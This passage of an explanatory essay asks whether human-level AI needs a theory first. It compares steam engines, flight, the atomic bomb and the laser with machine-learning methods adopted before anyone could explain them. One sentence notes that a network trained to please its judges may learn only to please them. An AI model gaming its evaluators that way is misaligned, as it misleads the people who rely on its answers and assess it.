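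Mitchell, Crutchfield and Hraber note in *Dynamics, Computation, and the "Edge of Chaos"* that they have not disproved the general idea, which nobody had stated rigorously. Langton had also warned that λ is a poor guide when cells have few states and few neighbours, as Packard's did. *Complexity Classes in the Two-dimensional Life Cellular Automata Subspace* (Magnier, Lattaud and Heudin, 1997) examined 1,296 relatives of the Game of Life and found that λ did not predict which rules were chaotic, but that rules with gliders did lie near a boundary between order and chaos. That boundary may well be special, but an engineer cannot find it by calculating λ, and being near it does not make a system good at any particular task.

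### Broader proposals

Three more recent proposals are much wider in scope. The best known is the free-energy principle of the neuroscientist Karl Friston. It uses a quantity from statistics that resembles the free energy of physics:

F = −ln p(o) + D

Here p(o) is the probability of an observation under the observer's model of the world, and D measures how far the observer's beliefs are from those given by Bayes' rule. Suppose someone thinks that rain is 50% likely, and that the pavement gets wet 90% of the time when it rains and 10% of the time when it doesn't. The overall probability of a wet pavement, p(o), is then 50%. If the person sees a wet pavement and still thinks rain is 50% likely, D is 0.51 and F is 0.69 + 0.51 = 1.20. Raising the estimate to the correct 90% reduces D to zero and F to 0.69.

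Friston argues that anything that maintains itself in a changing world must behave as if it were keeping its variational free energy low. It can do this by revising its beliefs, or by acting so that its observations match what it expects, as an overheated animal does when it moves into the shade. Isomura and colleagues (2023) found some support for this free energy principle in a dish of rat neurons that learned to separate two mixed signals. A model based on the principle predicted how the neurons' responses would change. But Aguilera and colleagues (2022) examined simple mathematical systems and found that the conditions the principle needs held only in a narrow range of cases, which are unusual for living things.

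Kearney (2026), in *Information as Maximum-Caliber Deviation*, calls the principle a leading framework for modelling self-organisation, but reports the complaint that its predictions are too similar to those of other theories for anyone to refute it. Friston replies that the principle is mathematics, so nobody should expect to test it in that way. Researchers can test active inference, the more specific theory of behaviour that goes with it. This defence makes the principle less useful as a law of design, because if it describes every system that persists, an engineer can't use it to pick out the intelligent ones.

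Assembly theory, developed by the chemist Lee Cronin, the physicist Sara Walker and others, gives each object an assembly index, the smallest number of joining steps that can make it from basic parts when anything already made can be reused. The word ABRACADABRA has an index of seven, because three steps make ABRA, three more add C, A and D, and the last attaches another ABRA. In 2021 Cronin's group reported that, among about a hundred molecules, only those from living things had an index above roughly 15. Cronin and Walker have since presented the theory as a way to explain and measure selection in general.

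Hector Zenil and colleagues object that the index is essentially a form of data compression, which computer scientists have studied for decades, and that it doesn't explain selection. Robert Hazen and colleagues calculated in 2024 that some molecules can exceed the threshold without life. Cronin and Walker's group disputes both criticisms. If the theory is right, it would help people recognise the products of evolution, which is a different task from designing them.

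In 2023, the mineralogist Robert Hazen and a group of other scientists and philosophers proposed a "law of increasing functional information". The functional information of an arrangement is −log₂ p, where p is the fraction of all possible arrangements that perform some function at least as well as it does. For example, if a machine with 100 on-off switches works in only one combination of settings, that combination has 100 bits. Under the proposed law, functional information will increase if many different arrangements of a system undergo selection for a function. The law is meant to cover minerals and stars as well as living things.

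In the 1990s Stuart Kauffman, who later denied that any laws determine evolution, thought simulations might lead to a new fundamental force that counteracts the drift towards disorder. The physicist Murray Gell-Mann, a founder of the Santa Fe Institute, answered in Horgan's article that science needs no such force, because known physics already allows order to grow where energy flows. Hazen's group proposes no new force, but its law is hard to apply because nobody can list all the possible arrangements of a living cell, and the result would depend on the function and the surroundings. Critics also say the law comes close to restating natural selection. Neither this law nor assembly theory has won general acceptance.

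### How much of the premise survives

The premise that there are no established laws is false for some self-organising systems. Turing's equations, the exponents of phase transitions and the relations of Jarzynski and Crooks are all exact or well-tested results, and chemists can use Turing's equations to choose a pattern in advance. But there is no established theory from which somebody could derive the design of a mind, which is mainly what the critics mean. *Complexity, Artificial Life, and Artificial Intelligence* reports that the field still lacks a general framework for describing, understanding and controlling complex systems.

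More laws of the kind physicists have already found might not be enough to design a mind. Universal laws hold across many materials because they don't depend on most of the details. A magnet and a fluid can share a critical exponent and have almost nothing else in common. Similarly, an intelligent brain and an unintelligent network could both be at the same critical point, and a designer would have to know which details make only one of them intelligent.

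## Whether machines have come before their theories

People who want to build AI without a theory of intelligence often cite earlier machines that were built before their theories. Steam engines ran for more than a century before anyone explained what limits them, and the first aeroplane flew without a full theory of flight. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) cite both cases in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, and write that people still train neural networks by methods found largely through trial and error. The precedents are real, but the engineers knew more than this summary suggests, and some other machines could not be built until a theory existed.

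### Steam

Thomas Newcomen's engine of 1712 pumped water out of mines. Steam filled a cylinder under a piston, a jet of cold water condensed the steam to leave a partial vacuum, and atmospheric pressure pushed the piston down. According to Visualizing Energy's *Maximum efficiencies of engines and turbines, 1700-2000*, only about 0.5% of the fuel's energy became useful work. The engine was still worth running at a coal mine, where fuel was cheap.

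The engineer John Smeaton improved the steam engine by experiment. *Smeaton vs Watt* (Masterton, 2024) describes 130 tests in which Smeaton changed one factor at a time, such as the valve timing or the load on the piston. The engine he then built in 1772 was 25% more efficient than any before it.

James Watt gained much more by changing the design. Cosmos' *Full steam ahead* explains that Watt saw that Newcomen's engine wasted energy by heating and cooling the same cylinder at every stroke. His 1769 patent added a separate vessel, the condenser, which stays cold while the cylinder stays hot. Masterton rates Watt's engine as three times as efficient as Smeaton's, though *A treatise on the cornish pumping engine* reports that Smeaton himself estimated it was twice as efficient. Watt's engine still turned only 2 to 3% of the fuel's energy into work.

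Watt had no general theory of heat engines, but he had made careful measurements. He found that water expands about 1,800 times when it boils, and that steam can bring roughly six times its own weight of cold water to the boil. The chemist Joseph Black explained the second result to him as latent heat, the heat that water absorbs as it turns to steam and gives back as it condenses. Watt later said that Black's theory had not suggested the condenser, but that Black's way of reasoning and experimenting had helped him a great deal.

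The theory came in 1824. Carnot, in *Reflections on the Motive Power of Fire*, wrote that people barely understood how steam engines worked and that attempts to improve them were "directed almost by chance". Carnot imagined an ideal engine that can run in either direction. Forwards, it produces work as heat passes from a furnace to something colder. Backwards, it uses the same amount of work to return the heat to the furnace. If a better engine could get more work from the same heat, it could drive the ideal engine backwards and have some work left over. The pair would then produce work for ever from nothing, which Carnot took to be impossible. So no engine can beat the ideal one, whether it uses steam, air or anything else, and the limit depends only on the two temperatures. In its later form,

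maximum efficiency = 1 − (cold temperature ÷ hot temperature)

with both temperatures measured from absolute zero. An engine with steam at 100°C and a condenser at 30°C can turn at most 1 − 303/373, or 19%, of its heat into work. With steam at 200°C, the limit is 36%.

Real engines were then less than 5% efficient, according to Kostic (2024), in *2024 Key Reflections on the 1824 Sadi Carnot’s “Réflexions”*. Carnot also made the important mistake of thinking that an engine only moves heat, when it turns some of the heat into work. Rudolf Clausius corrected this and, as *Reflections of Sadi Carnot* (2025) shows, used Carnot's principle to define entropy, a central quantity in thermodynamics.

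Meanwhile, engineers kept improving the steam engine. The economist Alessandro Nuvolari describes how those working on pumping engines in Cornwall's mines steadily shared improvements. *The Pursuit of Efficiency and the Science of Steam* (2023) concludes that these practical gains and the theory of heat developed together, and that the theory then guided engineers in the most fruitful direction. By the early 20th century, steam engines had reached 25% efficiency.

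### Flight

The Wright brothers started with more theory than Newcomen did. They sized their wings with an equation that NASA gives as

L = k × V² × A × c

L is the lift in pounds, V the speed in miles per hour and A the wing area in square feet. The lift coefficient, c, depends on the wing's shape and its angle to the wind. The number k, named after the same John Smeaton, is the force on a flat plate of one square foot moving through air at one mile per hour. Its accepted value was 0.005.

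The Wright brothers designed their 1901 glider to lift 250 pounds, including the pilot, in a 15-mile-per-hour wind, but it produced about a third of the predicted lift. That October, Wilbur Wright traced part of the error to Smeaton's air-pressure coefficient, k (*Wilbur Wright to Octave Chanute*, 1901). Other researchers had already published measurements about a third lower than Smeaton's, which suggested a value of 0.0033. The modern value is 0.00326.

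Correcting k reduces the predicted lift from 250 pounds to 165, still about twice what the glider produced. The brothers therefore also doubted their values of c, which came from tables by the German glider pilot Otto Lilienthal. They mounted a curved surface and a flat plate on a bicycle wheel, fixed the wheel to the front of a bicycle and rode through calm air. According to Lilienthal's table, the two should have balanced with the curved surface at an angle of 5 degrees, but they balanced at 18.

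They then built a wind tunnel, in which Wright expected to measure a wing shape at every angle up to 30 degrees in half an hour. According to *The 1901 Wright Wind Tunnel*, they tried more than 200 shapes and studied 57 of them thoroughly. Wright had written that he was "absolutely certain" that Lilienthal's table contained a serious error. The tests showed that the table was right for Lilienthal's own wings but did not apply to the brothers' longer and thinner ones.

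There was a good deal about flight that the Wright brothers never understood. Culick (2003), in *The Wright Brothers*, notes that they had no equations for how an aircraft rotates, so they could not calculate whether it would be stable. When their machine pitched up and down in 1904, they moved the engine back, which made the problem worse. They discovered the mistake after one flight, and later carried up to 70 pounds of ballast at the front. The simple argument for why weight at the front helps came more than 30 years later.

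A theory of lift already existed in part. In the circulation theory, the air around a wing behaves as if a circular flow were added to the oncoming wind, so it moves faster above the wing than below. The lift on each metre of wing is the density of the air times the wind's speed times the strength of the circular flow. This let people calculate a lift coefficient from a wing's shape instead of measuring it. For a thin, flat and very long wing at 5 degrees, the modern coefficient is 2π × sin 5°, or about 0.55. A commentary on David Bloor's book *The Enigma of the Aerofoil* says that the German mathematician Wilhelm Kutta predicted lift quite well this way in 1902, a year before the Wrights' first powered flight. Kutta had drawn on Lilienthal's observation that air should leave the back edge of a good wing smoothly, so practice had helped theory here too. British experts resisted the idea for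 years. A review of Bloor's book in the magazine Flying says that manufacturers meanwhile built tens of thousands of aeroplanes without worrying about the question.

Friction was a separate problem. Physicists had known the equations for a fluid with friction since 1822, but could not solve them for a wing. In August 1904, eight months after the Wrights' flight, Ludwig Prandtl proposed that friction matters only in a thin layer of air next to the surface, the boundary layer. The equations are much simpler there and can be solved step by step from the front of the wing to the back. John D. Anderson Jr. writes in Physics Today (2005) that hardly anyone outside Göttingen noticed the theory for several years, and aircraft designers did not make serious use of it until the late 1920s.

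So the Wrights had a partial theory, which they corrected by measurement. They lacked a complete theory, and did not need one to fly.

### The bomb and the laser

The atomic bomb came about differently. When a neutron splits a uranium-235 nucleus, the nucleus releases two or three more neutrons, which may split other nuclei. If each fission causes two more, 80 doublings turn one fission into about 10²⁴, roughly the number of atoms in half a kilogram of uranium. If each causes only 0.9 more on average, one fission leads to about ten in all and the reaction dies out. A lump that is too small loses too many neutrons through its surface to explode even weakly.

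Nobody could have discovered the atomic bomb by trying ever larger lumps of uranium. Uranium-235 makes up only 0.7% of natural uranium, and separating enough of it took enormous factories, which no government would have built on a hunch. In 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls calculated that about 600 grams might be enough. Their estimate was far too low, since a bare sphere needs about 50 kilograms, but it showed that an aircraft could carry a bomb. The uranium bomb that destroyed Hiroshima in 1945 had not been tested at full scale.

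The laser also began with a calculation. In 1917 Albert Einstein worked out that light passing an atom in a high-energy state can make it give off more light of exactly the same kind. An atom in the lower state absorbs the light instead, so a beam grows only if more atoms are in the upper state than in the lower one. For the red light of a ruby laser, only about one atom in 10³⁰ is in the upper state at room temperature, and heating cannot raise the share above half. Physicists who understood this looked for ways to pump atoms into the upper state. Charles Townes and colleagues did it for microwaves in 1954, and Theodore Maiman built the first laser, a ruby one, in 1960. Inventors had been making glass tubes of glowing gas for a century, but so far as anyone knows, none of them had turned one into a laser.

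Even these machines were built before their theories were complete. The physicists who built the bomb had no full theory of the nucleus, and had to measure how readily neutrons split uranium. But they needed enough theory to know that there was a threshold for a self-sustaining reaction, and roughly where it lay. That let them measure their progress towards it. In Chicago in 1942, Enrico Fermi's team stacked uranium and graphite layer by layer, and judged from the rising neutron count how close the pile was to the threshold.

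### When trial and error is enough

People can build without a theory if they can recognise success, if a partial success is visible and leads to a better one, and if they can tolerate many failures. A Newcomen engine that burned slightly less coal was slightly better, and its owner could see this from the fuel bill. A glider that flew further was closer to an aeroplane. But somebody who doesn't know what to measure would see little difference between half a critical mass of uranium and a tenth of one.

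Failure in early flight experiments was sometimes fatal. Lilienthal died after a glider crash in 1896, and Percy Pilcher and John Montgomery also died in crashes, but these accidents left others free to try again. The Wrights made failure less dangerous by testing small pieces of sheet steel in a wind tunnel before they trusted a wing to carry them.

Small neural networks are also cheap to test. Simon and colleagues point out that researchers can record every parameter at every step, which makes experiments unusually easy to design and repeat. Training one of the largest models can cost hundreds of millions of dollars, but engineers usually try out changes on smaller ones. It is less clear that AI can be tested safely. A system that millions of people use can harm people who never agreed to take part in a trial, and a very capable one might do irreversible damage.

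Success is easy to recognise in some tasks, such as writing a program that runs or winning a game. It is much harder to tell whether advice about the distant future is good, and a network trained to please its judges may learn only to please them.

AI most resembles steam power in that partial success is useful. A model that answers more questions correctly than its predecessor is more useful, even if it is still far from doing everything a person can. Critics can reply that human-level intelligence might instead require crossing a threshold, as a nuclear chain reaction requires a critical mass. Hubert Dreyfus, an early critic of AI, joked that by the field's standards the first man to climb a tree had made progress towards the moon. The critics could be right, but physicists could explain why uranium has a threshold and calculate it, and nobody has done the same for intelligence.

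Smeaton's tests are a more serious warning. He adjusted nearly everything that could be adjusted in Newcomen's engine but gained only 25%, because no adjustment of those parts could produce a separate condenser. His position closely matches Loosemore's fear that AI research was stuck extending old designs. If today's networks resemble Newcomen's engine, engineers will need a change of design like Watt's. But Watt made his with some measurements and a rough understanding of heat, almost 60 years before Carnot's theory.

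### The failures that people forget

A list of machines that came before their theories is bound to be selective, because people remember the ones that worked. If inventors without a theory attempted 100 machines and ten succeeded, a history of those ten would read the same as if there had been only eleven attempts. One success is enough to refute the claim that a machine can never come before its theory, but a list of successes does not show how often attempts without a theory work.

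Alchemy is the obvious case missing from these examples. For well over a thousand years, alchemists tried to turn cheaper metals into gold. They could run many trials, and assayers could tell real gold from false. But lead and gold differ in their atomic nuclei, which no furnace or acid can change, so a metal that came out yellower was no closer to being gold. The AI researcher Ali Rahimi has compared machine learning to alchemy, and a critic might say that fluent writing no more shows progress towards intelligence than a yellow colour showed progress towards gold.

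AI should be tested as assayers tested alchemists' metals, with tests that an imitation fails. For AI, these would be unfamiliar problems of many kinds, with answers that people can check. The alchemists' metals kept failing the assay, however yellow they became. A machine that passed more and more of these tests would have a better claim to human-level intelligence than those metals had to being gold, although it might still fail other tests.

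The search for perpetual motion failed too, and Carnot cited its long record of failure as evidence that the goal was impossible. The people who sought it had never seen a perpetual motion machine, whereas would-be aviators had seen birds and AI researchers know that brains exist. These examples show that flight and human-level intelligence are physically possible, but not that a particular method of achieving them will work.

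Walter Vincenti, an aeronautical engineer who became a historian of technology, gives another reason to think the successes were not just luck. The Society for the History of Technology's *Walter Vincenti* describes his view that engineers have a kind of knowledge quite different from scientific theory. In one case from his book *What Engineers Know and How They Know It*, designers who lacked an adequate theory of propellers systematically varied the propellers' features and mapped the results. Smeaton and the Wrights worked in much the same way. So the record supports the claim that people can build things without a complete theory if they measure carefully, but not the broader claim that they can do so without knowing what they are doing.

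Vincenti also took part in a case where theory came first and was misleading. *The Experimental Assessment of Engineering Theory as a Tool for Design* (Vincenti, 2001) describes a 1946 calculation which suggested that a triangular wing would have less drag at supersonic speed if its thickest part were further forward. Vincenti's group tested two such wings in a wind tunnel at about one and a half times the speed of sound, and the one with its thickest part further forward had more drag. The calculation had left out friction, which is greater where the airflow is turbulent. To find where the flow was smooth, the group coated the wings with a liquid that was mostly glycerin, ran the tunnel, and dusted them with talcum powder, which stuck wherever the surface was still wet. Turbulent air dries a surface faster, and only about a quarter of the surface was still wet on the wing with its thickest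 part further forward, compared with three quarters on the other.

People forget theories that led to poor designs as readily as they forget failed inventions. The bomb and the laser are therefore a selective sample too, and cannot show that a theory usually leads to a working machine.

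## Machine learning methods that worked before they were explained

The history of machine learning is more direct evidence about AI than the history of steam engines or lasers. Since the 1950s, machine learning researchers have sometimes had a theory before a working method, and sometimes the reverse.

### Perceptrons

In 1958 the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt introduced the perceptron, a machine that learned to classify simple images. Light sensors fed a layer of units through fixed connections, and connections with adjustable weights led from these units to the output. The output switched on if the weighted sum of its inputs exceeded a threshold. When the answer was wrong, the machine raised the weights on the active inputs if the output should have been on, and lowered them if it should have been off.

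Theory caught up quickly. By 1960 Rosenblatt and colleagues had shown that this rule finds suitable weights in a finite number of steps, as long as suitable weights exist. A version of this convergence theorem from 1962 also limits the number of mistakes along the way:

number of mistakes ≤ (R / m)²

Each example is a point whose coordinates are its input numbers. R is the distance from the origin to the farthest point, and the margin m is the distance from a correct dividing line to the nearest point. If R is 1 and m is 0.1, the perceptron makes at most 100 mistakes, however many examples it is trained on.

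Sometimes no suitable weights exist. Suppose the output should be on when exactly one of two inputs is on, a task known as exclusive or (XOR). Call the weights a and b and the threshold t.

- With both inputs off, the sum is 0 and the output must stay off, so t is at least 0.
- With only the first input on, the output must be on, so a is greater than t.
- With only the second on, b must be greater than t for the same reason.
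- With both on, the sum a + b is therefore greater than 2t, which is at least t. The output switches on when it should stay off.

Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved broader limits in their 1969 book *Perceptrons*. For example, a perceptron can tell whether an image has an odd or even number of lit points only if at least one unit in its first layer is connected to every point. These results saved people from looking for weights that don't exist, but they cover only networks with one layer of adjustable weights, or with units that are each connected to only a small part of the image.

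Adding one hidden unit between the inputs and the output lets a network compute XOR. *Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation*, by Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, gives an example. The hidden unit has a threshold of 1.5, so it switches on only if both inputs are on, and it then subtracts 2 from the output unit's sum. The output unit also receives 1 from each active input and has a threshold of 0.5. One active input gives a sum of 1, which switches the output on, while two give 1 + 1 − 2 = 0, which leaves it off.

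Minsky and Papert knew that hidden units could help, but nobody had a good rule for training them. They offered an "intuitive judgement" that extending perceptrons to many layers would be "sterile", and said that confirming or rejecting this judgement was an important problem. In a 1971 report aimed at funding agencies, they said almost nothing was known about one kind of network with hidden units, but they believed it could do little more than a simple perceptron.

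Many people took Minsky and Papert's book as a case against neural networks in general. Olazaran (1991), in *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research*, describes a controversy that ended in the late 1960s with neural networks rejected and reopened in the late 1980s, and argues that evidence alone never settles such disputes. Minsky and Papert blamed the decline on the lack of a better learning rule. On either account, researchers had a theorem about simple networks but had only guessed, wrongly, about deeper ones.

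### Backpropagation

The better rule was backpropagation. Several people found versions of it independently, and Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams made it widely known in *Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (1986). They replaced the perceptron's threshold with a smooth curve, because a threshold has a slope of zero everywhere except at the jump, where it has no usable slope. With a smooth curve, the chain rule gives the slope of the error with respect to every weight.

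So mathematics supplied the procedure but no reason to expect good results, since gradient descent can get stuck at a local minimum, short of the best weights. Rumelhart and colleagues acknowledged this and relied on experiments. In one, a network with two hidden units learned to recognise whether a row of six on-off inputs was symmetrical, after 1,425 passes through all 64 patterns. In another, they trained a network on 100 of 104 facts about two family trees, and it got the other four right.

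Rumelhart and colleagues found that their networks rarely got stuck in poor minima. When one did, it had just enough connections for its task, and adding a few more opened ways around the minimum. They concluded that although they could not guarantee a solution, the method found one "in virtually every case". Theorists later showed that the missing guarantee was a real gap by constructing a set of 125 examples on which even a network with no hidden units, four weights and a threshold has a false minimum.

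In the 1988 edition of *Perceptrons*, Minsky and Papert predicted that networks trained by gradient descent would fail to scale up, because of local minima, very large weights and slow learning. They also argued that no general learning method could be practical, because there was no general theory of how neural networks work. This second argument is close to the claim that human-level AI must wait for a theory. Engineers have since tested the prediction about scale, using gradient descent to train networks with hundreds of billions of parameters, still without such a theory.

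### Two methods that began as theory

For support vector machines and boosting, the theory came before the method. In the 1960s and 1970s Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis worked out conditions under which success on a sample carries over to new cases. One lesson from this work is that a dividing line with a wide margin tends to generalise well, even if each example has many input numbers. In 1992 Bernhard Boser, Isabelle Guyon and Vapnik published a practical method for finding the line with the widest margin, which became the support vector machine.

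The method can separate classes that no straight line can separate if features are added to the data. XOR, for example, becomes solvable when each example is given a third input that is on only when the first two are both on. A mathematical shortcut called the kernel lets a computer use huge numbers of such features without listing them. The error surface is shaped like a bowl, so training can't get stuck in a false minimum.

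Boosting began with a question that Michael Kearns and Leslie Valiant asked in the late 1980s. If a program can learn rules that are only slightly better than guessing, can it always combine them into an accurate one? Robert Schapire proved in 1990 that it can, and with Yoav Freund turned the idea into a practical method, AdaBoost, in 1995. AdaBoost learns one weak rule after another, each time giving more weight to the examples that earlier rules got wrong, and then takes a weighted vote. If every rule beats guessing by at least g on the reweighted examples, then after T rounds

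share of training examples wrong ≤ e^(−2g²T)

If each rule is right 60% of the time, g is 0.1. After 461 rounds, the limit on the vote's training error falls below one in 10,000, so with 10,000 training examples the vote must get them all right.

Both methods did very well for about two decades. Boosting made fast face detection possible in 2001, and support vector machines became a standard choice for classifying text and images. Then in 2012 a neural network called AlexNet won the ImageNet competition, in which programs name the objects in photographs. Its five best guesses left out the right name for about 15% of the pictures, compared with 26% for the runner-up. Most researchers working on images, speech and language soon switched to neural networks. Support vector machines remain useful for small datasets, and boosted decision trees are still among the best methods for data in tables,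 such as bank records.

Theory therefore led to methods that worked and lasted, but somebody still had to choose the features or the kernel, and for photographs nobody knew how to choose them well. Neural networks learned their features from the data. Boosting also surprised its inventors, who expected AdaBoost to start memorising once it stopped making mistakes in training. Instead, it often kept improving on new data. In 1998 Schapire, Freund and colleagues attributed this to growing margins, but Leo Breiman then built a variant with larger margins that did worse on new data.

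### Why large networks generalise

The success of neural networks exposed a problem in the theory of generalisation. A model that does well on its training examples may just have been lucky, and the more models there are to choose from, the likelier it is that one of them fits by luck. The classical theory turns this into a guarantee. In one simple version, if it takes b bits to write down all of a model's parameters and there are n training examples, then with 95% confidence

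error on new data ≤ error on training data + √((0.69b + 3) / 2n)

Each extra bit doubles the number of possible models, so a larger model needs more examples for the same guarantee. If a model has ten 32-bit parameters and is trained on 50,000 examples, its error rate on new data should be at most 4.7 percentage points above its error rate in training.

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, trained a network with 1,649,402 parameters on CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small training images in ten classes. At 32 bits each, the parameters take about 53 million bits, which makes the square root in the theory's bound about 19. The bound therefore limits the error rate on new images to 1,900%, which is uninformative because no error rate can exceed 100%. Even with one bit per parameter, the limit would be 338%. Yet without any of the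 usual measures against memorising, the network classified every training image and 85.75% of new ones correctly.

Zhang and colleagues showed with a simple experiment that many cleverer ways of measuring size would still not give a useful limit. They gave every training image a random label, so that a picture of a frog might be labelled a truck, and trained the same network in the same way. It again got every training image right, but only 9.78% of new ones, about what guessing would give. Any guarantee that depends only on the network and the number of examples must also allow for this 90-point gap between training and new data, so it cannot explain why the gap was only 14 points with the true labels.

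The networks could even fit images of pure noise. A larger network trained on more than a million randomly labelled ImageNet pictures, in a thousand categories, still learned over 95% of the labels. Zhang and colleagues also proved that a simple network with 2n + d parameters can match any labels for n examples of d numbers each. For CIFAR-10's colour images, that is 103,072 parameters, a sixteenth as many as their network had.

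Size was also a poor guide to how well a network would classify new images. A simpler kind of network with 1,735,178 parameters also fitted the true labels perfectly, but classified only 52% of new images correctly. The network's design and the data therefore both matter a great deal. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) adds that a proof that a training method reaches low error may have no bearing on generalisation.

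Neural networks may generalise partly because of which solution gradient descent reaches. Suppose two weights only have to add up to 2. The pair 100 and −98 would work, but gradient descent that starts from zero raises both equally and stops at 1 and 1. Zhang and colleagues show that in linear models it generally ends at a solution with small weights like this. They add that this doesn't explain why some network designs generalise better than others.

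Textbooks had also taught that error on new data falls and then rises as models grow, because small models miss real patterns and large ones fit accidents in the data. *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off* (2018) describes a second fall as models grow further, and calls the whole curve double descent. The error typically peaks when a model is just large enough to fit its training data exactly. At that size there may be only one way to fit every point, including any errors, and the result can swing wildly between the points. A larger model can fit them in many ways, some of them smoother.

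Theorists might have anticipated double descent. *A Brief Prehistory of Double Descent* (2020) lists related work going back to 1989, much of it by physicists studying simple learning systems. The curve is also not a universal law. *Class-wise Activation Unravelling the Engima of Deep Double Descent* (2024) mentions later research suggesting that double descent may not be inherent to deep learning.

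Some theorists have since obtained guarantees below 100% for real networks. One way is to compress the trained network and count the bits that remain. With 50,000 examples and no training errors, the formula above gives a guarantee below 100% only if the compressed network fits in about 18 kilobytes. This is progress, but it came years after engineers began using such networks.

### Batch normalisation

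In 2015 Sergey Ioffe and Christian Szegedy of Google introduced batch normalisation, which rescales the numbers inside a network during training. If a unit outputs 2, 4, 6 and 8 for four examples, the method subtracts their average and divides by their standard deviation to get about −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. The network can then learn to rescale and shift these values. According to *Batch Normalization* (2015), a leading image classifier using the method matched its original accuracy with 7% of the training steps.

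As the early layers of a network change during training, so do the numbers they pass to the later layers, which have to keep adjusting. Ioffe and Szegedy called this internal covariate shift and thought their method, batch normalization, worked by reducing it.

Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2018), in *How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?*, deliberately reintroduced the shift in layers' inputs. They added random noise after each normalisation and changed its average and spread at every step. The later layers received less stable inputs than in a network without normalisation, but training went almost as well as with ordinary batch normalisation. The same amount of noise stopped an unnormalised network from training at all. When they instead measured the shift by how much each layer's gradient changed after the earlier layers were updated, batch normalisation often increased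 it.

Santurkar and colleagues proposed instead that batch normalisation makes the error surface smoother. The slope then changes less from one point to the next, so training can take larger steps. They supported this with measurements and with proofs that hold under certain conditions. They also found that other ways of rescaling worked about as well, including some that made the inputs less stable.

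The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) calls batch normalisation indispensable but notes that the original explanation for it does not seem valid. That explanation still led researchers to the method, so a mistaken theory can be a good source of ideas if people test the result.

### The alchemy dispute

In December 2017 Ali Rahimi, then at Google, accepted an award at NIPS, the field's main conference, for a 2007 paper with Ben Recht. The paper described a fast way to approximate kernel methods, which include support vector machines. Rahimi argued in his speech that "Machine learning has become alchemy."

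Rahimi accepted that machine learning worked when he compared it to alchemy, since alchemists had helped to develop metallurgy, dyes and glass despite their mistaken ideas about gold. He thought using methods without understanding them was good enough for photo-sharing services, but not for systems that affect health care or public debate. He described engineers who could not tell why a network had stopped working after a small change in their software. One of his examples was batch normalisation, which people justified by saying it reduced internal covariate shift, without knowing why reducing the shift should help. Santurkar and colleagues published their experiment five months later.

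Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Facebook, answered the next day, according to Synced (2017). In *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, LeCun calls the comparison insulting and, more importantly, wrong. Understanding is good, he writes, but inventing new methods is another important goal, and in the history of technology the inventions have "almost always" come first. His examples are the telescope, the steam engine, the aeroplane, radio and the computer. His reason is that theorists prefer simple phenomena and turn to a complicated one only when it has become important in practice.

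LeCun then argues that Rahimi's attitude is dangerous. He says researchers abandoned neural networks for over ten years, although the networks worked well in many situations, because nobody could guarantee that training would succeed. They turned to methods with proofs, which LeCun compares to looking for lost keys under a street light when you know you dropped them elsewhere. He says criticising people because theory hasn't caught up with their work is like criticising James Watt for not being Carnot, and that anyone unhappy with the state of the theory should work on it.

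LeCun's list supports his case less clearly than he suggests. Radio did come before information theory, as he writes, but James Clerk Maxwell predicted radio waves from equations in the 1860s, more than 20 years before Heinrich Hertz produced them. Alan Turing described a universal computer mathematically in 1936, before anyone built an electronic one. LeCun's account of the lost decade also leaves out that neural networks lacked today's data and computing power, and that support vector machines often gave better results on the small datasets of the time. But he is right that people who insisted on guarantees would have passed over the more promising method.

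In *Response to Yann LeCun*, Rahimi narrowed the disagreement by agreeing that "alchemical approaches are important" because they speed up progress. He also says that mathematics for its own sake won't help. He wants simple experiments and theorems about small building blocks, so that newcomers can learn what experts know by intuition. Santurkar and colleagues' noise test was an experiment of this kind. LeCun kept to his view. MindBlog (2018), reposting a news story from Science, quotes his remark that "Engineering is messy" and his worry that too much emphasis on understanding could slow innovation.

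Neither of them thought researchers should wait for a theory before building anything. They disagreed about how much effort to spend on understanding and whether it was safe to rely on the results in the meantime.

### From 2020 to 2026

Engineers continued to adopt methods without an explanation of why they worked. *GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (Shazeer, 2020) changed one part of the transformer, the type of network behind most language models. In each layer, the original version of this part multiplies its input by a table of weights, sets negative results to zero and multiplies by a second table. Shazeer instead multiplied the input by two tables separately, passed one result through a curve and multiplied the two results number by number. One result acts as a gate that controls how much of the other gets through.

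Shazeer made the tables smaller so that every version had the same number of parameters and needed the same amount of computation. On held-out text, the loss fell from 1.677 for the standard design to 1.633 and 1.636 for the two best variants, so they assigned about 4% more probability per word or word fragment to the correct missing text. The gain is small, but in shorter runs it was larger than the variation between repeated runs of the same design. Scores on later language tests were noisier, though the new variants did best on most of them. He offered no explanation and wrote, "we attribute their success, as all else, to divine benevolence."

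*Dependency-Aware Semi-Structured Sparsity of GLU Variants in Large Language Models* (2024) reported that one of these variants, SwiGLU, was the most widely used in recent language models. Six years after Shazeer's paper, *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) still described the reasons for SwiGLU's success as "poorly understood". It proposes an explanation based on condition numbers, which here measure how much faster training corrects some kinds of error than others.

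Reasoning models, which are language models that write out long working before they answer, were a much larger advance. Developers train them by reinforcement learning, in which a program rewards good results instead of showing the model what to write. The basic mathematics is old. In 1992 Ronald Williams, who co-wrote the backpropagation papers, published a rule for adjusting a network's parameters so that its average reward tends to rise. In effect, the rule makes answers that get a higher reward than usual more likely and other answers less likely.

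Nobody could tell from the rule that it would produce good reasoning in a language model. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported training a model this way, mainly on problems whose answers a program could check. The model's accuracy on a difficult American mathematics competition rose from about 16% to 71%. Its working became longer, and it began to check earlier steps, although nobody had given it examples of this. DeepSeek had also tried rewarding each step separately and searching through a tree of possible steps. Both ideas had plausible arguments behind them, but neither worked well enough to use.

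Researchers then argued about what the training had done. One group reported in 2025 that the original models could solve at least as many problems as the trained ones if they were allowed hundreds of attempts, which suggested that training mostly made existing abilities more reliable. Another group found new abilities after longer training. Researchers had taken the rule for adjusting the parameters from theory, but they discovered what it could achieve by trial and error and explained the results afterwards.

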